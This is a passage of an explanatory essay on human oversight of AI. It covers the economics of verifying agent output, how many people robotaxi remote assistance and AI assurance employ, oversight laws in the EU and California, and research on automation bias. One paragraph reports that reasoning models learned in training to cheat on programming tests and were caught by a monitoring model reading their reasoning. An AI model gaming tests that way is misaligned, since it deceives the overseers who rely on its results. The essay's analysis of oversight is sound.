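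In an interview with Murray for *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, Catalini compares this hidden risk to technical debt, the repairs programmers will need to make later because they took shortcuts. His example is the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one large sell order and the US stock market briefly lost most of its buyers. The crash shows that automated systems can fail faster than people can understand them. It is weaker evidence that hidden debt builds up slowly, since those algorithms were much simpler than today's agents and the trouble came from how they interacted.

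### Can AI do the checking?

A company that cannot afford a human check can use another AI system instead. In the model, an AI check costs ξ / K, where ξ is the amount of computing the check requires. As computing power, K, grows, this cost falls below that of any human expert. If an AI could check the contract at a cost of 2, the contract would seem to move into the Safe Industrial zone.

Catalini, Hui and Wu think that using AI to check an AI agent's work would often give companies false confidence, because an agent and a checker built on the same model, or on models with similar training, are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent makes errors in 10 of 100 contracts, and the company believes its checker misses one error in ten. The company would expect one bad contract to get through, but a checker with the agent's blind spots might miss eight.

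They represent this risk with a correlation penalty, κ, which multiplies the rate at which agents drift away from what people want. In the long run, alignment settles at:

τ = T / (T + η × Δm)

If the human time spent on steering and checking (T) is 0.2, the drift rate (η) is 0.5 and the gap is 0.4, alignment settles at 0.5. An AI checker with a penalty of 4 raises the drift rate to 2, which lowers alignment to 0.2.

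This calculation assumes that AI checks do not work. They are supposed to narrow the gap, and if they closed it completely, Δm would be zero and alignment would be perfect, however large the penalty. The warning follows only if the gap in the equation remains the one that human checkers would leave, which is a reasonable treatment if the AI checks do not work. Catalini, Hui and Wu also state that the penalty is much greater than 1 without estimating it.

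Whether an AI checker helps also depends on what it replaces. In the example, a checker that catches two errors in ten is much worse than a human expert who catches nine, but better than no check. It could still do harm if the company trusted it and gave AI far more work, because the total number of undetected errors might rise even if a smaller share of errors went undetected.

Catalini, Hui and Wu themselves cite a case that supports using AI checkers. Some reasoning models learned during training to cheat on programming tests instead of fixing the code, and researchers could see this because another model was reading the cheating models' reasoning. The paper also recommends using checkers from different model families, whose errors should overlap less. The economic case against AI checking AI is therefore strongest when a company uses nearly identical systems and when the checker replaces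 a competent person.

### When human judgment lasts

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb give people a more durable role. In an early working paper, they treat AI as an improvement in prediction. They distinguish prediction from judgment, the work of deciding what each possible outcome would be worth.

The invoice agent might predict a 5 percent chance that a supplier's new bank details are fraudulent. If fraud would cost the company $5,000, the expected loss is $250, so the company should hold the payment if a delay would cost less than that. Somebody still has to judge how much a delay would cost, including the annoyance to an honest supplier, and that effort is more worthwhile when the prediction is good enough to act on. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb conclude that prediction and judgment are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable, as long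 as judgment is not too difficult.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) develop the idea in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, which models tools that extend people's mental abilities and takes its title from Steve Jobs's description of computers. In their model, such tools replace skill in carrying out a task but always complement "opportunity judgment", the ability to notice that something is worth starting or improving. Other kinds of judgment may or may not be complements. If an agent can rebuild a company's ordering system in a day, an employee who notices that the system is losing customers becomes more valuable.

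Catalini, Hui and Wu think AI makes execution cheap, and they expect agents to learn to spot opportunities and choose actions for themselves. They think people's time will remain scarce. A manager who can judge one agent's contract may not have time to judge the contracts of a hundred agents working at once.

Researchers also disagree about whether the human advantage will last. By their own account, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb assume a fixed "flexibility gap", because a machine has to rely on judgments that people specified in advance, whereas a person can adapt. If the gap stays fixed, better tools make flexible people more valuable and full automation less likely. Catalini, Hui and Wu expect the gap to shrink as companies record more of what experts do. For example, when a lawyer corrects a contract drafted by an AI agent, the correction can become training data for the next agent.

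Catalini put this more bluntly in an interview, Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, where he called arguments that scope, taste or judgment will protect people's work from AI "mostly cope". But he also said that human work will remain valuable in frontier research, where somebody has to think of the right experiment, and in deciding what is worth doing. Both sound a lot like opportunity judgment. He expects machines to match people at handling unfamiliar situations within a decade, so his disagreement with Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb is mainly about how long the human advantage will last.

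The value of human checking probably depends on the kind of decision. A company can record thousands of corrections to contracts and learn fairly soon which ones mattered. It makes few decisions about which business to enter, and it never sees what would have happened had it chosen differently. An AI agent has much less to learn from on decisions like these, so human judgment should stay valuable for longer.

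### How much depends on the assumptions

Catalini, Hui and Wu's model takes wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing power as inputs, and it is not fitted to data. The curves in their charts are illustrations. The model can explain how a shortage of checking might arise, but not when it will arise or how large it will be. The paper cites some evidence that companies check too little, including reports from Google's DORA research group that link greater use of AI to less stable software releases. That fits the model, but releases might also be less stable because teams are releasing more software or still learning new tools.

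The production equation counts an agent's work as zero if it is too expensive to check, even if almost all of it is correct. Because contracts are too expensive to check, an agent that drafts 99 good ones out of 100 would add nothing to capacity. Human work counts in full without any check, even though a lawyer's contract has the same feedback delay as an agent's, so the company may wait just as long to discover a flaw in it. A lawyer has professional duties and can be sued, which is a good reason to trust the lawyer more, but it doesn't justify counting the lawyer's unchecked work at full value and the agent's at zero.

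The model also treats each task as either affordable to check or not, although companies can check samples. If a company used an agent for 1,000 similar contracts and had experts check 50 of them at 200 each, it would spend 10,000 on checking, or 10 per contract. It could then stop using the agent if the error rate were too high. Catalini, Hui and Wu expect sampling to become unavoidable, but their equations account for little of its benefit.

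Checking may also get easier, and for some work it is already easy. Catalini, Hui and Wu point out that people can safely use a result without understanding how the machine found it, as long as the result itself is easy to check, as with protein structures and mathematical proofs. A computer can verify a proof written in a formal language, but checking other proofs may take mathematicians a long time, as with the 722 manuscripts that Karpathy mentioned. The scarcity of human checking therefore depends heavily on how much work people can convert into a form that is easy to check.

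Some researchers already see checking becoming abundant. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), subtitled "From Evaluation Scarcity to Evaluation Abundance", takes its name from a TypeSafe AI product. One vendor's product would be weak evidence about checking in general. Still, Catalini, Hui and Wu have not ruled out such abundance. Their result that agents will outpace human checkers assumes that the tools and rules for checking stay fixed while computing power grows. If the same computing power also shortened feedback delays, the gap might narrow.

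The most important assumption Catalini, Hui and Wu make is in how they define human verification. Once a check becomes measurable, as when a program has to pass an automatic test, they count it instead as execution, which machines can do. By this definition, Karpathy's autoresearch hardly used human verification in its experiments, because an automatic score decided which changes to keep. Since human verification then includes only what cannot yet be measured, it remains scarce no matter how much of today's checking is automated. Even if automatic tests replaced 99 percent of that checking, the few people doing the rest could still be expensive and hard to find.

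## How many people does oversight employ, and how many could it?

Even if human checking stays scarce and well paid, it may not employ many people. The estimate of 330 clerks in the invoice example came from a simple formula:

overseers = decisions × share reviewed × hours per review / working hours per person

Suppose a bank's AI agents decide whether to refund one million disputed card payments a year, and a person spends six minutes reviewing each decision. The reviews take 100,000 hours a year. A full-time employee works about 1,800 hours a year, so the bank needs about 56 reviewers. If the agents later make ten million decisions a year but people review only 5 percent of them, the reviews take 50,000 hours and the bank needs about 28 reviewers, half as many as before.

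| Decisions a year | Share reviewed | Minutes per review | Overseers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100% | 6 | 56 |
| 10 million | 10% | 6 | 56 |
| 10 million | 5% | 6 | 28 |
| 10 million | 5% | 30 | 139 |
| 100 million | 1% | 6 | 56 |

More AI therefore creates more oversight jobs only if the share reviewed falls more slowly than the number of decisions grows, or if reviews take longer. Reviews may well take longer, because the average case gets harder if the bank sends people only the doubtful refunds. At 30 minutes each, reviewing 5 percent of ten million decisions takes 139 people.

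By the same arithmetic, one person can do 18,000 six-minute reviews a year. If reviewing became a major occupation and employed a tenth of US workers full time, those roughly 17 million people would complete about 306 billion reviews a year, or two to three a day for every US resident. At $40 an hour, each review would cost $4, and all of them together about $1.2 trillion. Agents may eventually make enough decisions to keep that many reviewers busy, but their owners would have to think the reviews were worth the money.

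Narayanan and Kapoor also count specifying tasks, limiting access and designing automatic stops as control, so their forecast does not require anything so extreme. The amount of this work depends more on the number of systems and the variety of their uses than on the number of decisions the systems make. An engineer who caps the size of refunds does the same amount of work whether the agent handles a thousand refunds or a million.

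### How many robotaxis one person can oversee

Robotaxis are a useful test because companies have published figures for both the cars and the people who oversee them. The cars have no driver on board, but in a confusing situation, such as an unusual road closure, a car can signal a remote worker for advice.

In February 2026, US Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven self-driving vehicle developers how they use such workers. Most described a similar arrangement. At Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, remote specialists can offer information or advice but cannot steer or brake, according to Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. Tesla also lets its operators drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort.

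Waymo runs robotaxis in several US cities. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that its 3,000 cars drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week, with about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time. That is about 43 cars per agent.

Waymo's service runs day and night, so it must employ more than 70 agents. A year has 8,760 hours, so keeping one desk staffed all the time takes nearly five people who each work 1,800 hours a year. If Waymo keeps 70 desks staffed around the clock, it needs about 340 people, or one for every nine cars. This ratio of employees to cars is the one to use when estimating how many jobs oversight creates.

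Covering the same distance with human drivers would take far more people. At an average of 15 miles an hour, four million miles take about 267,000 hours of driving a week, which is full-time work for roughly 7,700 drivers. On these assumptions, there is one remote assistance job for every 23 driving jobs that the same mileage would support. Waymo told Markey in its letter that it also creates work for mechanics, electricians, cleaners and security staff, and that remote agents are a relatively small part of the staff supporting its cars. Most of those other jobs involve looking after vehicles and buildings, not overseeing AI.

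About half of Waymo's remote agents work in the Philippines. The other half, including the team that deals with collisions and the police, work in the United States. Remote oversight can therefore create jobs outside the country where drivers lose theirs.

### Whether the ratio is improving

Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, had roughly one remote agent for every 15 to 20 driverless cars in 2023, according to a company statement to CNBC quoted in Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles*. Waymo's ratio is 43 cars per agent, so the number of cars per agent appears to have more than doubled in under three years.

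Much of that improvement may come from differences in how the companies counted cars. Cruise's figure refers to cars in driverless operation, while Waymo's 3,000 is its whole fleet, including cars that are charging or being cleaned. If Waymo's cars average 15 miles an hour, its weekly mileage means that about 1,600 are moving at a typical moment, or 23 per agent. Others will be waiting for passengers, so the ratio comparable to Cruise's is probably between 23 and 43. Waymo declined to give Markey the exact ratio, calling it confidential business information.

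How often the cars need help would be a better measure of progress. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said in a comment reported by Gizmodo that a Cruise car started a remote session every four to five miles and that people were assisting the cars 2 to 4 percent of the time. Waymo says its requests per mile have fallen materially and that it expects staffing to change accordingly, but it has not published the rate. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often people intervene.

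Seventy agents could not secretly drive Waymo's 3,000 cars, but they could handle frequent requests for help. A commentary quoted by Human Progress argues that so few agents could cover the fleet only if the cars handled the vast majority of situations alone. But Waymo's cars cover about 340 miles for each hour that an agent is on duty, so if they requested help as often as Cruise's did, an agent would receive a request about every 48 seconds. An agent could keep up with that rate, because Waymo says that a typical exchange lasts only seconds and that the car usually resolves the question itself before the agent answers.

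Remote agents spend part of their time waiting for requests, which limits how many cars each agent can cover in a small fleet. If each car needs help 3 percent of the time, 20 cars generate only 0.6 of a full-time job. But two cars may need help at once, and Cruise answered more than 98 percent of requests within three seconds. Under a standard queueing formula that assumes requests arrive at random, a fleet of 20 cars with its own agents would need three of them to keep the chance of a wait below 3 percent. A fleet of 2,000 cars would need fewer than 80, because busy moments in some places tend to coincide with quiet ones in others. Each agent could therefore cover at least 25 cars instead of about 7, without any improvement in the driving software.

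Better software can raise the ratio further. Motional, another of the seven companies, said that about 90 percent of its remote sessions in 2022 were for getting around unusual stationary obstacles. By 2026 that share was about 6 percent, because the cars had got better at changing lanes and avoiding things. The software learned to handle one kind of problem, but the total number of sessions did not necessarily fall. Motional also uses its agents' suggested routes as training data to reduce the need for help. The agents are like the lawyers in Catalini, Hui and Wu's account of AI work, whose corrections train the next system.

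A shortage of overseers can also limit how many machines operate. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and reduces the number of available cars if necessary. Such a company has to hire more staff to grow, at least until its cars need less help. Breaks also increase the number of staff needed. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, gives its agents a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, so it needs about 13 percent more people than it would without the breaks.

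### The lift operator's job

Lift operators had a similar job to a robotaxi's remote agents, but they worked inside the machine. Early lifts needed a person to control the speed, stop level with the floor and work the doors. Automatic controls took over these tasks, although many buildings kept operators for years afterwards, partly to reassure passengers. An alarm button and a telephone line eventually replaced the person in each lift, and a single control room can take calls from thousands of lifts.

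Bessen, whose work on bank tellers supports the more hopeful view of automation, found that by 2010 automation had eliminated only one of the 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census, that of lift operator. This is reassuring about occupations in general but less so about overseers, because the lift operator's remaining work was almost entirely oversight of a simple and reliable machine. Once passengers trusted the lift, they had little other reason to pay for an operator.

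Remote driving assistance is harder to eliminate than lift operation because streets are much less predictable than lift shafts. But both cases suggest that overseers keep their jobs longest where situations keep arising that the machine cannot handle, or where the overseers also do other work that people value.

### Counting the jobs that already exist

Today's AI overseers are hard to count because many of them have other job titles. The US government's standard list of occupations, last revised in 2018, has no entry for people who oversee AI. Official statistics probably count a bank employee who reviews an AI agent's refunds as a customer service representative, and they count a radiologist who checks an AI's reading of a scan as a radiologist.

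One part of oversight work is AI assurance, which means measuring and communicating whether AI systems are trustworthy, through services such as audits, risk assessments and performance tests. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a report by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, estimated that 524 firms sold such services and employed 12,572 people, or about one UK worker in 2,700.

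Only 84 of the 524 firms specialise in assurance. The others are 225 AI developers, 182 firms with broader businesses and 33 companies that use AI themselves. Some of their staff build testing software, run training courses or give advice, so the count includes people who never check individual AI systems. It also leaves out universities, charities and most people who oversee AI as part of another job. By comparison, DSIT's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* counted 86,139 workers in the whole UK AI sector, though the two studies define their firms differently.

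A 2023 government study had counted only 17 specialised firms. DSIT takes the increase as evidence of rapid growth, but counts of a new industry also rise when researchers look for it more thoroughly. The counts also depend heavily on definitions. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) refers both to 524 companies in the market and to 161 UK-based assurance firms. Its employment figure of about 12,500 is essentially the one from 2024.

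DSIT's 2024 report suggested that the market might grow from £1.01 billion to £6.53 billion by 2035. Ten months later, DSIT's roadmap raised the possible total to £18.8 billion if the country removed barriers to AI adoption. Each worker in the industry now contributes about £80,000 a year. If that stayed constant, the first forecast would mean about 81,000 jobs and the second about 234,000, or roughly one UK worker in 145. That would be a substantial profession, but not a main form of human work. There would be fewer jobs if AI took over much of the testing.

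Firms already struggle to recruit for these jobs, because assurance can require knowledge of machine learning, law and technical standards at once. DSIT wants to create a recognised profession with a code of ethics and eventually a certificate. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* reports that a consortium for this purpose had formed by June 2026, with BCS, the UK's professional body for computing, leading the work on professional standards.

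Data labellers, who write or grade examples that developers use to train and test AI models, could also be counted. Someone who marks a model's answer as dangerous is checking AI, but usually on a sample before release, not while the model is making decisions about customers. Headcounts can also overstate the amount of work, because much of it is casual. If 10,000 people each graded answers for three hours a week, they would do the work of fewer than 900 full-time employees.

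The people who run AI governance inside companies are hard to count for a similar reason. A company might create a new job, head of AI governance, or add an AI inventory to the duties of its existing privacy officer. Job advertisements are also ambiguous. An advertisement for an accountant who can supervise agents describes an oversight job if supervision fills most of the week, but an accounting job with new software if it takes an hour.

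New duties can still support employment. If AI makes a loan officer's paperwork faster but adds an hour of checking each day, the bank needs more loan officers than it would without the checking. A count of AI overseers would leave out these extra jobs. The official count of assurance jobs therefore probably greatly understates the total amount of human oversight, but counting everyone whose job includes some checking would greatly overstate it.

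### The oversight that laws require

Without legal requirements, companies choose how much of their AI's work to review. Laws can raise that share, but most specify who should oversee AI and what the overseer must be able to do, not how many people a company must employ.

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, has contained such a rule since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law, but in the first two cases the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. A borrower who is refused a loan could ask the bank to have a person review the decision. This creates work in proportion to the number of complaints, and people may complain about only a tiny share of decisions.

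Article 22's reach depends largely on the word "solely", and a company cannot satisfy the article just by having an employee approve automated decisions without reviewing them. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily, even though the lender makes the final choice. The same year, an Amsterdam appeal court found that humans had played little more than a symbolic part in some of Uber's decisions to cut off drivers' accounts over alleged fraud.

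The EU's AI Act has broader requirements for AI in high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Article 14 obliges developers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, resist automation bias, disregard their outputs and stop them. Under Article 26, organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These organisations can choose existing employees and can usually decide how many cases those employees examine.

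Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. If a system produced 100,000 matches a year and two people each spent six minutes on every match, the checks would take 20,000 hours, or about 11 full-time jobs.

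An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force in July 2026, delayed the law's high-risk duties. For uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, the start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties now begin on 2 August 2028. Any jobs that depend on these duties may also come later.

California has taken a narrower approach to decisions about workers. On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which bars employers from relying solely on AI to discipline or dismiss employees from 1 July 2027. If an employer relies primarily on an automated system, a person has to corroborate its output, for example with personnel records or witness interviews (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*). The employer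 may not use output that the reviewer cannot corroborate or finds inaccurate or misleading.

Suppose California employers made 100,000 such decisions a year and each took three hours to corroborate. This would be enough work for about 167 full-time employees. But if 5,000 employers shared the decisions equally, each would have only 60 hours of this work a year, so a personnel manager would probably do it alongside other work.

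The same package also bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace the judgment of a licensed professional, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*. Lawyers may not hand core work such as drafting briefs to AI, according to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026), which carries the governor's announcement. The rule for lawyers could preserve many more hours of employment than SB 947 because it requires a person to do the work, not just oversee it.

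Another law in the package, SB 951, will make it easier to count the jobs lost to AI. From January 2027, when a mass layoff results wholly or substantially from automation, employers will have to report how many people it affects, in which occupations, and what functions they are automating. The state will publish summaries. Employers do not have to report how many people they hire to oversee the new systems, so the notices will show job losses more clearly than new oversight jobs.

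Audit requirements create work for outside specialists. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and California has provided for a register of AI auditors. A register may help companies find qualified auditors, but a legal requirement gives them more reason to hire one. The White House accord of September 2026, whose signatories include Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia, also provides for external auditors. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) reports that the accord is described as "morally binding", but it has no legal force, so the companies could abandon the audits without breaking the law.

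Even strict audit laws might employ few people. If 20 leading developers each needed ten auditors for three months a year, that would make 50 full-time jobs. An audit examines a system and its developer's procedures, so its cost hardly changes if the number of customers doubles. Auditing every business that uses AI would employ far more people than auditing the companies that build the most capable models.

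### Protecting people or preserving posts

Requiring human involvement can protect the people whom AI affects, the people who would otherwise lose their jobs, or both. American railways show how these aims can diverge. Diesel locomotives did not need a fireman to tend a boiler, as steam locomotives had, but in 1937 the unions won an agreement that kept firemen on most diesel engines. They defended the job partly by arguing that a second person could watch the track and take over if the driver fell ill. In 1963 arbitrators appointed under an act of Congress allowed railways to abolish about 90 percent of the firemen's posts on freight and yard engines.

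The fireman had become a kind of overseer. A second lookout might sometimes have prevented an accident, but the railways were paying for one on nearly every engine, regardless of the danger. The agreement clearly protected the firemen's incomes for a generation, but its benefit to passengers and other railway workers is much harder to show.

According to the commentary quoted by Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three robotaxis, because they worried about both traffic safety and the jobs of millions of taxi drivers. They have since loosened the requirement. With one operator for every three cars, Waymo would need 1,000 people on duty instead of 70, and about 4,900 employees instead of 340.

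With only three cars each, the additional operators could watch continuously and notice problems that the car had missed, which Waymo's agents do not do. But people may not do this reliably, and they can also introduce mistakes, so a required ratio does not guarantee safer cars. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent gave it incorrect information, according to Markey's office.

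SB 947 more clearly protects the people whom AI affects. It does not require an employer to keep anyone in a particular post. The reviewer must look for evidence, and the employer cannot act on a claim the evidence does not support. A dismissed worker must also receive a written notice naming someone to contact, and can ask for a description of the data the system used. The worker therefore has a way to challenge the decision even if the reviewer finds few errors.

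The word "primarily" is a weak point in the law, because an employer could avoid the duty to corroborate the AI's recommendation by claiming it was only one factor among several. The new rules on dismissal are also narrower than a version vetoed in 2025, which would have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors.

The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) sponsored several of the bills, including SB 947. Unions have an interest in preserving jobs, but they also represent the people an automated system might wrongly dismiss. The ban on AI drafting for lawyers is harder to defend as a protection for the public. Invented cases in a brief may harm a client, but requiring lawyers to check every citation would address that problem directly and still let them use AI. John Schulman has also warned about regulation that protects jobs.

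Required audits can also fail because the auditor uses a poor test. DSIT's roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum report which found that as many as 38 percent of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. DSIT also notes that none of the bodies accredited by the UK's national accreditation service yet offers a certificate in AI assurance. A law that requires audits before there are good standards for them may create jobs for auditors before the audits protect people.

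A required review also becomes less valuable as AI improves. Suppose a system makes one mistake in every 1,000 decisions, a review costs $4 and a reviewer catches half the mistakes. Finding one mistake takes 2,000 reviews on average and costs $8,000. This may be a reasonable price for preventing a wrongful dismissal, but not for correcting a $50 refund. If the system improves to one mistake in 10,000 decisions, the cost rises to $80,000. A law that still required a person to review every decision would employ as many people as before to prevent a tenth as many mistakes.

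## Do human overseers catch AI's mistakes, and will they keep the skill to?

The cost of a required review depends on how many mistakes the reviewer catches. In the last example, the reviewer caught half, but real reviewers may catch far fewer, partly because of how automation changes their jobs. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued this about industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She observed that designers who regard people as unreliable try to replace them with automation. The operator keeps the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, and also has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

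### Rare cases and lost practice

An operator usually takes over because something has gone wrong, so the work demands more skill than usual. But an operator who mostly watches gets little practice. Bainbridge noted that experienced operators bring a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while beginners overshoot in both directions. An experienced operator who has only watched for months may control the process no better than a beginner.

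Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting and seeing the result. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge described operators who arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, which somebody who has to take over within seconds cannot do.

The invoice agent could have a similar effect on the company's clerks. A clerk who has paid invoices by hand for ten years may know that one supplier always bills late and that another has used the same bank since the 1990s, so a false invoice looks odd to her. Her successor, who has only seen the agent's list of payments, may not notice the false invoice. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would lack those skills.

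Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in the job itself. A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. If the computer weighs more factors and works faster, the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. She called this "an impossible task". The task is less hopeless when checking is much easier than doing the work, or when the overseer has information the machine lacks. For example, a clerk can phone a supplier to ask about new bank details, even if an AI agent is better at reading invoices.

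### Attention and automation bias

Watching for rare events is difficult even for skilled people. Bainbridge relied on research by Norman Mackworth, who studied lapses of attention for the British air force in the 1940s. In his best-known experiment, people watched a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours and reported whenever it jumped twice the usual distance, which happened 12 times every half-hour. They missed about 15 percent of these double jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter or slightly more in each later half-hour.

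Bainbridge concluded that nobody can keep up effective visual attention to such a display for more than about half an hour. That is stronger than Mackworth's result, since his volunteers still caught nearly three quarters of the jumps at the end. But the jumps came every two and a half minutes on average. The overseer of a good agent may wait days for its next serious mistake, which probably makes it harder to stay alert.

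Alarms can monitor a system instead of people, but then somebody has to notice if an alarm stops working. Bainbridge also doubted the traditional remedy of making operators keep a log, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A clerk who has to tick a box marked "delivery record checked" can also do it without paying attention.

Automation bias can mislead people even when they are paying attention. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students fly a simulated aircraft while watching gauges. Some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event visible on the gauges, the students who relied on it missed roughly 40 percent of these events, while those without an aid missed about 3 percent. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed it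 most of the time, although the experimenters had told them the gauges were completely reliable.

Language models can have the same effect on professionals. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, along with recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored about 73 percent, against 85 percent for those whose recommendations were all correct. They evidently caught or ignored some of the errors, because copying every recommendation would probably have lowered their scores far more. But all of the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

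Supervising AI may also be tiring. In a survey of about 1,500 US workers that Boston Consulting Group researchers described in Harvard Business Review in 2026, people whose work required close oversight of AI reported more mental fatigue and information overload. The survey can't separate the effects of overseeing AI from those of a demanding job. A better test would assign people to supervise different numbers of agents and count the errors they missed over a full working day.

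### Whether people and AI do better together

The largest body of evidence comes from experiments that compare people, AI and the two combined. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies. It draws 370 comparisons from 106 experiments that measured all three and were published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so most resemble human-in-the-loop oversight.

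Vaccaro and colleagues measured the differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores vary). People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, the combination would score 6.4 points higher than people alone and 2.3 points lower than the better of the two.

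The results depended on the kind of task. When people had to choose from a fixed set of options, the human-AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). When they had to create something, such as text or an image, the combination did slightly better than either alone (g = 0.19). The gain on creative tasks rests on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. This is discouraging for oversight, because approving or rejecting an AI's decision is a choice from a fixed set of options.

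Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered even more. When people alone beat AI alone, the combination did better than both (g = 0.46). When AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than AI alone (g = −0.54). One group of researchers tested the same kind of AI assistance on several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and people with AI 69 percent. In identifying birds, AI alone was again right 73 percent of the time, but people alone reached 81 percent and people with AI 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the AI.

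An overseer can correct the AI's wrong answers but can also spoil its right ones. For a task with right and wrong answers, the final accuracy is:

accuracy = a × (1 − f) + (1 − a) × c

Whether an overseer improves on the AI's accuracy depends on how often the AI is right, what share of its right answers the overseer wrongly overrules, and what share of its wrong answers the overseer corrects. With hotel reviews, people wrongly overruled four more answers per 100 than they corrected, while with bird pictures they corrected 17 more per 100 than they wrongly overruled.

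A very accurate AI leaves the overseer little room for error. Suppose a company's AI system gets 990 of 1,000 decisions right, and an overseer corrects five of the ten wrong ones. If the overseer also wrongly overrules more than five of the 990 correct decisions, or about one in 200, the company makes more mistakes than it would without oversight. The company might still want the overseer, because some mistakes are much worse than others. Delaying a valid payment by a day, for example, costs far less than sending the money to a fraudster.

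Most of the AI in these experiments was not generative, so the same researchers later repeated the analysis for generative systems such as chatbots. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find studies, read them and extract the numbers, producing 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is lower than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so it is not good evidence of a decline.

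It also rests on only 171 comparisons, because few of the newer experiments tested AI alone. The researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work and relied on a second AI agent, from a different model family, to check more. They acknowledge that this agent may make mistakes similar to those of the agents it checked. They also excluded studies that had not passed peer review, which takes time, so many of the AI models tested are probably older than those people use now.

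Both analyses measure overall performance, which is only indirect evidence of how well people catch rare, serious errors. In the hotel and bird tasks, the AI was wrong more than a quarter of the time, so people had good reason to stay alert. Overseers of a more reliable system may do worse. But many participants were online workers with no special knowledge of the task and little at stake. Vaccaro and colleagues found that such workers benefited less from AI than other people did, so experienced staff might oversee AI better than the average participant did.

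### When the overseer takes the blame

An overseer who catches few errors may still shield the organisation that uses the AI from criticism. Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concludes that people mostly cannot provide the oversight that the policies require, and that requiring it legitimises flawed systems by making them seem safe. For example, a welfare office might buy an inaccurate fraud-detection system and answer its critics by pointing to the caseworker who approves every accusation.

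Green wants agencies to show, before they use an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. They would then need approval through a democratic process. This puts the burden of proof on the agency instead of the caseworker. Weak oversight does harm when it keeps a bad system in use that the agency would otherwise drop. But if the agency would use the system anyway, a caseworker who catches one false accusation in ten is better than none.

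Human overseers can also be blamed for accidents they had little control over. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

One of Elish's cases is the Air France flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris that crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots had little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, as Bainbridge might have predicted, and they let the plane stall. All 228 people on board died. Many accounts concentrated on the pilots' mistakes, but the pilots had few opportunities to practise because of the automation, and they had to take over just when the speed readings had failed.

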